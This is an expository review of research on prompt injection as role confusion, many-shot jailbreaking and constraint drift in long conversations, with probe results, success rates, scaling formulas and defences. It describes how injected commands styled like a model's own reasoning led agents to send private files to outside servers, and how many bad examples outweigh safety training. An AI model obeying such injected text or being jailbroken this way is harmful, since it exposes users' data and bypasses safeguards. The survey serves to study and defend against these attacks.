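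Johnson and colleagues argue that a simple mental label, "heard" or "imagined", can't explain this result. If errors came from losing the label, the imagined voice should make no difference.

People also consider whether a message suits its supposed source. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This method fails when a source contains something unexpected, such as a command to the reader on a page about tomatoes.

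A language model should have an easier task than people, because the role markers stay in its context window and people have no such labels.

### Role probes

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models make little use of that label and instead infer who is speaking mainly from the style of the text. When the style conflicts with the role tags, they argue, the model goes by the style. This is a form of the source confusion account.

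To test this, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They trained a probe to tell from the model's internal activity which tags surrounded a token. For the training data, they took passages of web text and put each one, unchanged, inside five kinds of tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply and tool output. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could have learned to recognize the writing style instead, because the user's messages have user tags and also read like a user's writing.

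If $h_t$ is the internal activity at token $t$, the probe's estimate that the token belongs to the user is its "Userness":

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

In one conversation about gardening, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This average was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. Inside the user tags, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%.

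They then moved users' text from 200 real conversations into tool tags, where an agent would encounter an injected command. In four open models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, Userness was still 76–88%, and the probability of tool output never exceeded 20%. Tokens also registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the input, and adding system tags made no difference.

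Training may explain why style has so much influence. In most training conversations, style and tags presumably match, so a model can do well by relying on either.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can't distinguish between sounding like a role and being that role, but the probes can't establish this. They show only that a user-like style and user tags shift the model's activity in overlapping directions. The model could still represent the true tags in some other way, just as the models in Gong's N-back experiments held accurate information that their answers didn't reflect. A probe trained on passages in which style and tags vary independently could test this.

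### From confusion to obedience

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages, each with a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but they varied the text around it in 212 ways, which changed how much the command registered as the user's. They measured Userness before the agent began its reply. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the lowest range of Userness and 70% of the time in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

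Userness also predicted success among commands with the same kind of surrounding text. This makes it less likely that the surrounding text made the agent more obedient for some other reason and raised Userness only as a side effect.

Stronger evidence comes from a test that changed the inserted text's style but not its argument. The text resembled the model's own reasoning, which a model normally relies on. When another model reworded the text to remove that resemblance, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). If the model had treated the text as someone else's argument, it should have rejected the absurd ones more often.

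Ye and colleagues suggest that a model could resist an injection either by recognising that the text came from a tool, which would protect it whatever the wording, or by recognising a kind of attack it had met in training. All but one of the models they tested obeyed ordinary hidden commands at most 2% of the time. When text in the style of the models' reasoning was added, 56–70% of attacks succeeded. The models therefore seem to have resisted largely by recognising familiar attacks.

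### Five internal signals compared

A probe can separate attacks from harmless text for the wrong reason, for example because the attacks are longer. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI compared five internal signals using harmless texts in the same format as the attacks. They tested two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts.

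The table gives the probability that a signal is stronger for a randomly chosen attack than for a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gupta and Tembey calculated separate scores for the attacks each model obeyed and the attacks it did not.

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
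| Probe for exposure to an injection, read just before the reply | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Resemblance to system text (role probe) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The last two signals were better at detecting attacks that failed. One likely reason is that blatant attacks are easy for a model to recognise and refuse. A probe can therefore detect an injection without predicting whether the model will follow it. Qin and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Tembey summarise, found the same. Their probe separated attacks from harmless text perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained directly on success averaged 0.953.

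The role probe's results fit the source confusion account, since obeyed attacks resembled privileged text more closely than harmless texts of the same form did. But they don't replicate the 2% to 70% result. Gupta and Tembey placed the outside material inside the user's message, so it had user tags, and they measured its resemblance to system text instead of its Userness.

The choice of attacks may also have affected the scores. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced 234 failed attacks on Gemma with reworked versions that succeeded, and these made up 41% of the attacks that Gemma obeyed. They used the same method for every reworked attack, so a signal that responded to the shared wording would seem to detect success. This is less of a concern for Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks were reworked, and the same three signals were better at detecting obeyed attacks.

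### Attention as a rival explanation

The attention measure did best on attacks that the models obeyed, which suggests a simpler account. A command might draw attention away from the user's task regardless of which speaker the model attributes it to. Hung and colleagues, who developed the measure, found that some attention heads shift from the original instruction to the injected one. Gupta and Tembey report that Hung's team also found a larger shift for the types of attack that succeeded more often.

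A single command in a web page can draw much of a model's attention away from the user's task. Suppose the task and the command each count as one token. If the task has an attention score of 5 and the page's 200 other words each have a score of 0, softmax gives the task 43% of the attention before the command is added. Adding the command with a score of 6 reduces the task's share to 20% and gives the command 54%. Attention dilution doesn't explain this drop, because the command barely lengthens the input.

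This doesn't explain why the command would have such a high score. The model may mistake it for the user's, in which case source confusion and diverted attention are two steps in the same process. Attention could also be a poor guide to the cause. A model has to attend to a command to carry it out, so any successful attack should affect attention, whatever made the model follow the command.

An experimenter could separate the two accounts by reducing attention to the command without changing how much it resembles a user's text, and then doing the reverse. Gupta and Tembey only measured the signals, but they recommend such interventions as a next step.

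Some failures don't fit either account well. Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in 634 turns where a probe had detected an injection. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A model that has called a command suspicious probably isn't mistaking it for the user's request. These cases are closer to goal neglect, although a model that fails to defend against a command doesn't always obey it.

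### How often injections succeed

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model failed to resist 0.01% of direct injections and 2.87% of indirect ones, according to Cross. In August, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These figures suggest progress if OpenAI's tests were equally hard both times.

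Indirect attacks may succeed more often because models are better at ranking two instructions than at distinguishing instructions from data. But the direct and indirect tests use different attacks, which could also explain the gap. Resistance is much lower in some other tests. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, it averages 70%, though that average includes some weak models.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

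If each of the 200 attempts had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The actual figure was 78.6%, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was vulnerable to others. GPT-6 Sol's indirect failure rate was 2.87%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 tries, but the number could be much lower for one task and much higher for another.

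Attackers can also change their approach after each failure. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers who did this often reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect scores on standard tests. OpenAI's direct tests in August partly addressed this problem by using attacks from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models.

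## Many examples that outweigh safety training

Unlike a prompt injection, examples can change a model's behaviour without giving it a command. If the input shows an assistant repeatedly complying with requests that it should refuse, a model may comply with the next one too. Training built refusal into the model's weights, so it isn't in the context window. The examples come later, so any interference with it is retroactive. A similar pattern can form without an attacker when an agent copies its own earlier actions.

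### The 2024 finding

Cem Anil and colleagues described this effect in Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Models still refused when given a handful of examples, but harmful replies became more likely as the number rose towards 256. Inputs this long had only recently become possible. Context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some held a million by the time of the study. Anthropic warned other developers before publishing and added safeguards to its own models.

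The effect followed a power law. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply. The quantity −ln p is zero when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. In its simplest form, the law for n examples is

$$-\ln p = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose C is 8 and α is 0.5, so that −ln p halves whenever the number of examples quadruples. The probability is then 0.03% with one example, 2% with 4, 14% with 16, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. Someone who tests only a few examples and then a great many can therefore mistake a smooth increase for a sudden failure.

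Performance on harmless tasks improved with more examples along the same kind of curve. Larger models, which tend to be better at in-context learning, often needed fewer examples before they gave harmful replies. Both results suggest that the failure comes from in-context learning, a useful ability that developers can't simply remove.

More recent models resist these attacks better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 32 examples. On one set of harmful requests, the small Llama-3.1-8B complied 63.5% of the time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied about 10% of the time. With 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 complied 11% and 12% of the time. This resistance is partly specific to prompts with many examples. When the conversation escalated gradually, GPT-4o failed 46% of the time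 on one set of requests and 100% on another.

### Prior odds and evidence

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) explains the curve as Bayesian inference. Training leaves the model with prior odds for each kind of behaviour that a context might call for. Following Bayes' rule, each example shifts these odds towards the behaviours under which it is more probable. If the examples are independent, their total evidence grows in proportion to their number, as in the earlier calculation about replies in French.

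In practice each further example adds less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this by multiplying the evidence from N examples by $N^{-a}$. With only two behaviours to choose between, this gives

$$\text{log-odds} = b + c\,N^{1-a}$$

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the model follows the examples. The starting point b is strongly negative for a behaviour that training has suppressed. The weight of the evidence is c, and a sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks.

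Suppose b is −10, c is 1 and a is 0.5. Before any examples, the odds against the bad behaviour are about 22,000 to 1. The square root of 100 is 10, so 100 examples bring the odds to even. The probability of following the examples rises fairly abruptly, from 5% at 50 examples to 90% at 150. If more safety training moves b to −20, the starting odds become 485 million to 1, but 400 examples still bring them to even.

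In general, the number of examples needed for even odds is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{c}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

A defence can change any of the three numbers:

| Effect of the defence | b | c | a | Examples needed for even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −10 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Lower starting point | −20 | 1 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Half the weight for each example | −10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Faster loss of value | −10 | 1 | 0.75 | 10,000 |
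| No weight for the examples | −10 | 0 | 0.5 | Never reached |

Two of these defences reach even odds of failure at the same number of examples, so that number alone can't show which one a developer has. Their failure rates differ a lot before that point. The lower starting point keeps the rate under one in a thousand for 171 examples, compared with 38 for halving the weight and 9 for no defence. A developer therefore needs to measure the whole curve, including the failure rate with no examples.

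Even with a smaller slope, enough examples will eventually outweigh safety training, unless they lose all their weight or their combined evidence levels off. In practice, it may be enough to make the number of examples required too large to fit in the context window.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with yes/no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The questions came from five sets of 1,000, and each set described a persona that training discourages. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B, giving it up to 128 examples. The formula's predictions on held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

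They also changed the starting point directly through steering, which means adding a vector associated with the persona to the model's internal activity. Steering moved the whole curve towards fewer or more examples, as a change in b should.

The high correlation is less convincing as evidence that the formula can predict behavior on longer inputs. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fit, so the result mainly shows that it can predict the curve for a new steering strength. They also fitted averages over many prompts, used only small open models, and chose questions for which they expected the change to be nearly complete within 128 examples.

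A follow-up, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), looked for the same shift inside a model. It gave the model lists of first-person statements by one persona and expressed the model's internal state as a mixture of persona vectors. The weight on the correct persona ended at an average of 0.96, where 1 would mean that persona alone. The vectors accounted for at most 85% of the variation in the state within a single sequence, so the state also contained other information.

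Other laws fit nearly as well. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted several laws to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and more for two others. But when they fitted whole curves from seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all four laws had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference but don't prove it.

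In their comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained to follow instructions had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour than the base version, but with enough examples the estimated probability of that behaviour reached its ceiling in both. Safety training seemed to have changed the prior, b, but not how the model responded to examples.

That may be true only of limited training. In the small models, a modest amount of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) mostly changed the prior. More fine-tuning also reduced the models' knowledge of the unwanted patterns, and larger models needed more of it before their priors shifted. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs affected that knowledge more and changed the curve's shape, so all four laws fitted less well.

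### The order of the examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Order Matters* that reordering the same examples changed performance about as much as choosing different ones, both in GPT-5 and in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. This conflicts with treating examples as independent evidence about one fixed behaviour, because the order of such evidence shouldn't matter.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that sensitivity to order doesn't refute the Bayesian account. They measure how much worse a model predicts than an ideal Bayesian would. Averaged over orderings, that loss is the sum of the loss that remains after averaging the model's predictions over the orderings and the amount by which averaging reduces it. Sensitivity to order therefore worsens predictions by a measurable amount, but a model can still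 be close to Bayesian on average.

This defends the account as an approximation, but it doesn't help a developer predict the effect of a particular ordering. The formula with b, c and a can't predict that either, because its only input is the number of examples.

### Fine-tuning and input cleaning

Anthropic reported in 2024 that a model fine-tuned to refuse such inputs still gave harmful replies, though only after more examples. In the formula, fine-tuning lowers the starting point. Classifying and modifying the prompt before the model received it worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

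Fine-tuning did better a year later. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts, including ordinary conversations and inputs with many bad examples followed by a proper reply. They also tested input cleaning, which strips role markers from the user's text so that the examples no longer look like real assistant replies.

The table gives the share of replies that two judge models rated appropriate, averaged over the judges. The third set of harmful requests used 28 examples, and the other tests used 48.

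| Test | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insulting the user | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

After fine-tuning, adding examples also no longer made harmful replies more likely in three of the four tests. In the first set, the likelihood still rose slowly, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures would begin at around 256 examples. That many examples would take about 32,000 tokens, but their tests went up to only 8,192.

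They think their result differs from Anthropic's because their training prompts included inputs without the standard role markers. When they left out those inputs, the model learned to resist only the kinds of input it had seen. Cleaning may have worked partly because a small model had trouble following the examples once the real markers were gone, and a larger model might still follow them.

With the defence, the model could still learn harmless tasks. It worked out a number rule from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Its style did change, and the judges, comparing pairs of replies from long everyday conversations, preferred the original model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one about 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery expect more varied training conversations to fix this.

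### One safe example at the end

Chen and colleagues' defence needs no training. Software adds one fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to the end of the input. With 32 bad examples, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate from 63.5% to 4.2%, GPT-4o's from 10.2% to 4.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 10.5% to 4.2%. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% in one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% in another.

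The position of the safe example made a very large difference:

| Position of the safe example | Failure rate | Reduction in the odds of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 63.5% | |
| Start of the input | 58.0% | 1.3-fold |
| Among the bad examples | 42.5% | 2.4-fold |
| End of the input | 4.2% | 40-fold |

The last column treats each failure rate as a single probability, which is a simplification because prompts differ. Even so, a formula based only on the number of examples can't explain a gap between 1.3-fold and 40-fold for the same text. An older defence that inserted ten safe examples into the prompt left the failure rate at 55%.

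A Bayesian account can allow for the greater influence of recent examples by dropping the assumption that the assistant's behaviour is fixed. If that behaviour can change partway through a conversation, the latest example is the best guide to the next reply. Laddha and colleagues' results on conflicting instructions may have a similar explanation.

Unlike the other positions, the end position also puts the safe example between the user's request and the reply, which may matter as much as recency. Putting the safe example just before the request would help separate the two effects, as would putting a harmless exchange about something else at the end.

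Chen and colleagues explain the defence as a correction to the model's internal representation of the request. They found that as bad examples accumulated, the activity at the end of a fixed request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that the example added after the request pushes this activity back towards the harmful region. But attention in these models only reaches backwards, so text after the request can't change how the model has already processed the request's words. The correction must happen later, as the model prepares its reply.

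It is also unclear whether the defence changes the starting failure rate or how quickly it rises with more bad examples. In a test that increased the number of bad examples from 32 to 256, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% without the defence and never exceeded 3.5% with it. A fixed reduction in the odds of failure would also fit these results, because it predicts a rise from about 1.5% to 3.5%. The figures are somewhat uncertain, since the paper's main table gives 39.5% for 32 examples, not 256.

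### Inference or interference

A model that gives an old blood pressure reading when the task is to give the latest one is wrong. By contrast, nothing in an input full of bad examples marks them as out of date. A text in which an assistant has misbehaved 200 times probably continues in the same way, so a model that predicts this may be interpreting the context correctly. It fails because it then acts on that prediction instead of adhering to its values, which would mean refusing regardless of what the context implies.

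The two accounts also predict different curves. In the cue-overload calculation, each competitor adds to the odds of a wrong answer, while in the other account each independent piece of evidence multiplies them. If the target starts with an attention score 10 higher than each competitor's, about 22,000 competitors are needed to make a wrong answer as likely as the right one. With *b* at −10 and the other values used above, 100 examples are enough. The difference shrinks as *a* approaches 1, because the evidence then also grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples.

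A better test is to vary what the examples show while keeping their length constant. If the examples act as evidence, examples of refusal should strengthen refusal and examples of compliance should weaken it. If length is responsible, both should weaken it. Ackerman and Panickssery's results support the evidence account. The original Llama model never gave a truly inappropriate reply after a long series of harmful requests and refusals, although it often did after a similar number of bad examples. However, the refusals may have been shorter than the harmful answers, so length may not have been constant.

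In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, however, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that length mattered more than whether the content was harmful, in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Evidence from bad examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. Both findings could be right, since Ackerman and Panickssery tested inputs of at most 8,192 tokens.

Longer context alone doesn't always make models more compliant. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section.

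Grok refused less often but didn't carry out more harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens, it could no longer complete even harmless ones. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its extra refusals. Random text seems to disrupt models in general, whereas consistent examples should push them in one direction.

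Evidence and retrieval may be parts of one process inside the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that learned to sort sentences under invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The models stored the class of each sentence at the label that followed it. When a new sentence arrived, about 90 attention heads attended to labels stored with the same class and copied them. This is retrieval by a cue, but the matching examples all have the same label, so they jointly support that label instead of competing.

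The circuit became fully active only when some label had appeared more than once. About two dozen other heads counteracted the influence of the most recent label, and without them the models became biased towards it. A model can therefore partly correct for recency, at least in this task.

Gao and Gao used at most 12 examples and no safety training, so their circuit may not explain what happens with hundreds of examples. Each head also divided a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, so adding more matching labels would bring little extra support from that head. This process alone is therefore unlikely to produce a steady rise up to 256 examples.

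A direct test of inference versus interference would be to tell the model, before the final request, that the examples came from a faulty assistant and no longer apply. If the model is inferring what the context calls for, the examples should lose most of their effect. If they interfere as old entries do, the statement should help much less and could even backfire, as Guo and colleagues' reminder of an outdated preference did with Qwen2.5-7B.

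## Constraints that slip during a long conversation

Instructions can also lose their effect in an ordinary conversation, without an attacker or a contrary command. A user might ask at the start for answers under 100 words, but thirty messages later the answers fill half a page. A constraint is a requirement like this one, which limits the form of a reply rather than its topic. Its gradual loss is a kind of drift. The constraint is the target, so interference from later messages is retroactive.

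There are three common explanations for why a model stops following a constraint during a long conversation. The constraint may get less attention as the conversation grows. Later messages, including the model's own replies, may compete with it. Or the model may still have the constraint available but fail to act on it.

### Attention to the system prompt

In an early study of drift, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might tell the chatbot to reply only in French, and the other to respond with lots of joy. To check the French instruction at a given round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and used a program to estimate the probability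 that the reply was in French. Across 200 conversations with different pairs of prompts, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less within the eight rounds.

Li and colleagues then tracked one attention head in the smaller Llama 2 7B through 12 conversations, measuring what share of its attention went to the system prompt. This share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level while the model wrote each reply.

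The plateau in the system prompt's share of attention during the model's replies suggests that the other speaker's text draws attention away from the prompt in a way that the model's own text doesn't. Under simple dilution, with attention spread evenly across all tokens, a reply that lengthens the conversation from 1,000 to 1,500 tokens should reduce the prompt's share by a third.

Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. In a simplified transformer, if the vectors for the system prompt lie within a narrow cone, the tokens the model generates stay close to that cone, while a user's words can point in new directions. They also show that random user tokens eventually spread over the whole space. For the 70B model, this is guaranteed only after more than 32,000 tokens, eight times Llama 2's context window, so it can't explain drift within eight rounds.

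The same paper also introduces split-softmax, a method for reversing the drop in attention to the system prompt. It replaces the prompt's share of attention $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so that the total stays the same. If the share is 4% and k is 0.5, the new share is 20%. Lowering k made the model follow its prompt better but reduced its score on a test of general knowledge. For the same drop in that score, split-softmax worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt. It helped more than repetition early in a conversation but less later on.

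These results show that drift and falling attention occur together, not that one causes the other. Li and colleagues also measured drift in the 70B model but attention in one head of the 7B model. The success of split-softmax doesn't settle the cause, because extra attention to an instruction should help whether unrelated text has diluted the attention it gets or similar text is competing with it.

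They also found that, as the conversation went on, the chatbot followed its own instruction less and began to follow its partner's. It had never seen its partner's instruction, only the replies shaped by it. This suggests that the conversation competes with the chatbot's own prompt for influence over its behavior. Low attention to its own prompt might explain why a chatbot stops speaking French, but not why it becomes joyful like its partner. Evidence accumulation can explain this, because each joyful message is another example of how speakers in this conversation behave.

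### Fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations. They collected 1,446 constraints from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and simulated 1,400 conversations in which a user asks 50 everyday questions in a row. They tested eleven models, most of them small or medium-sized and open. A reply counted as correct only if it met every constraint in force at that point.

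The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost between the first turn and the fiftieth. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the eleven.

| Constraints | Average loss | Loss for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, from the first turn | 26 | 11–12 |
| Three, from the first turn | 38 | 25 |
| One at first, then two more added | 63 | 40 |
| Added or replaced at random | 27 | 9 |

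A language model judged the replies. In a check on replies with known answers, it recognised 99% of the violations but only 88% of the replies that met the constraint, so true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than measured. It judged each reply separately, so its errors are unlikely to have caused the decline.

Lost text could be a more serious problem. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which may have included a constraint from the first message. Lost text can't explain the last row of the table, where every constraint in force was at most 15 turns old.

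Even when a conversation has only one constraint, the model's own replies may compete with it. A reply that breaks the constraint stays in the context window as an example, and the next reply may copy it. If a model never recovered from its first slip, a 0.6% chance of slipping on each turn would be enough for it to be breaking the constraint in about a quarter of conversations after 49 turns. A gradual decline in average compliance could therefore consist of sudden, lasting changes in individual conversations. Plotting each conversation separately would show whether this is the case.

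### Adding and replacing constraints

Part of the 63-point loss arises because the first turn has one constraint and the fiftieth has three. Suppose a model meets a single constraint 90% of the time at first and 64% of the time at the end, a drop equal to the average loss for a single constraint. If it met each of three constraints independently at the lower rate, it would meet all three only 26% of the time. That is a loss of 64 points, even if receiving the constraints one after another adds no difficulty.

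Even so, the timing seems to matter. Once the third constraint had arrived, models did worse than when all three had come in the first message, even though two of the constraints were more recent. This may be because models treat a constraint in a new message as a replacement for the old one, as Laddha and colleagues' results on conflicting instructions suggest. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble retaining earlier constraints or combining them with new ones.

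In other conversations, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, then often fell faster than it had after the first turn.

This resembles the build-up of proactive interference in people, such as Keppel and Underwood's participants, who forgot more on later trials than on the first. The new constraint is like the material people are asked to recall, and the constraints it replaced are like the material they learned earlier. The return to full accuracy also fits the comparison, because the model's first reply comes straight after the message that states the new constraint, which is like testing people's recall without a delay.

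Attention dilution alone predicts the opposite, that compliance with later constraints should start lower and decline more slowly. If all turns are equally long and attention is spread evenly, a constraint from the first turn loses 90% of its share of attention by turn 10. A constraint introduced at turn 41 starts with a smaller share but loses only 18% of it by turn 50.

A falling score doesn't show what went wrong, which weakens the comparison with people. If old constraints interfere, many failed replies should be intrusions, meaning that they satisfy the previous constraint. If those replies satisfy no constraint, a different explanation is more likely. For example, a model might infer from the frequent changes that each constraint is temporary.

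### Early answers that stick

A model's early replies can do harm even when the user never changes the request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

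Researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and arithmetic. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. Putting the same pieces into a single message kept 95% of the original performance, so the loss came from spreading them over a conversation and not from the rewording.

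The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times. The score near the top of the ten runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others. Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the problem to models proposing a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on that solution when new information contradicts it.

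This effect also occurs in short conversations. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both became much less reliable when they received the instruction in just two pieces.

The strongest evidence that earlier text interferes comes from a variant in which the user's last message repeated every piece. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% when given such a message alone, but 77% when the message followed a piecemeal conversation. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 84% to 67%. The last message contained everything the models needed, so the earlier exchanges must have caused the drop. This is proactive interference, because the premature answers came before the target, which is the final message.

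In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss in performance to a gap between what the user intends and how the model interprets it, rather than to a lack of capability. This is plausible for the early guesses, because the models weren't told that more information was coming. It explains less of the loss that remained after the final message, when the models had little left to guess.

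### Constraints that a model can still restate

A model can still have access to a constraint despite lower attention or competition. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested this access with DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs. Each brief has a question to study, five to eight hard constraints (such as a budget limit or a minimum number of participants), and three to five forbidden changes.

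Seven models each wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns. In the pressure condition, the user asked for changes such as a more novel idea, a stronger design, and an added component that would make the evidence harder to criticise. The system prompt included an instruction to refuse any change that would break a hard constraint.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to repeat the constraints word for word. The answer never went back into the real conversation, so it couldn't serve as a reminder there. The models repeated the constraints almost perfectly. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to fail at times, and these failures disappeared when Kruthof allowed it longer answers.

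Many of the final proposals still did not fully respect every constraint. The first two columns of figures show two judge models' assessments of how often this happened in the pressure runs even though the constraints had been restated correctly. For the last column, Claude Opus 4.6 checked the constraints one by one.

| Model | Runs not fully compliant, Opus 4.6 as judge | Runs not fully compliant, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not met |
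| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

### Stretched or broken

The rates for whole runs make most of the failures sound worse than they were, because a run counts as non-compliant if even one constraint is stretched. A constraint is stretched when the proposal pushes it to its limit or handles it ambiguously. With Opus as judge, 91% of the non-compliant runs had a stretched constraint but no clear violation.

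The result also depends on how the judge checks compliance. When Opus checked Flash-Lite's constraints one at a time, it found 7.6% unmet. No brief has more than eight constraints, so these failures can affect at most 61% of runs. But when Opus scored each proposal as a whole, it judged 76.3% of runs non-compliant.

When Opus scored Flash-Lite's proposals turn by turn, 42% were non-compliant on the first turn, before any pressure. The rate rose to 79% after the first request for changes and 87% by the fifth turn. GPT-5.4's rate never went above 21%.

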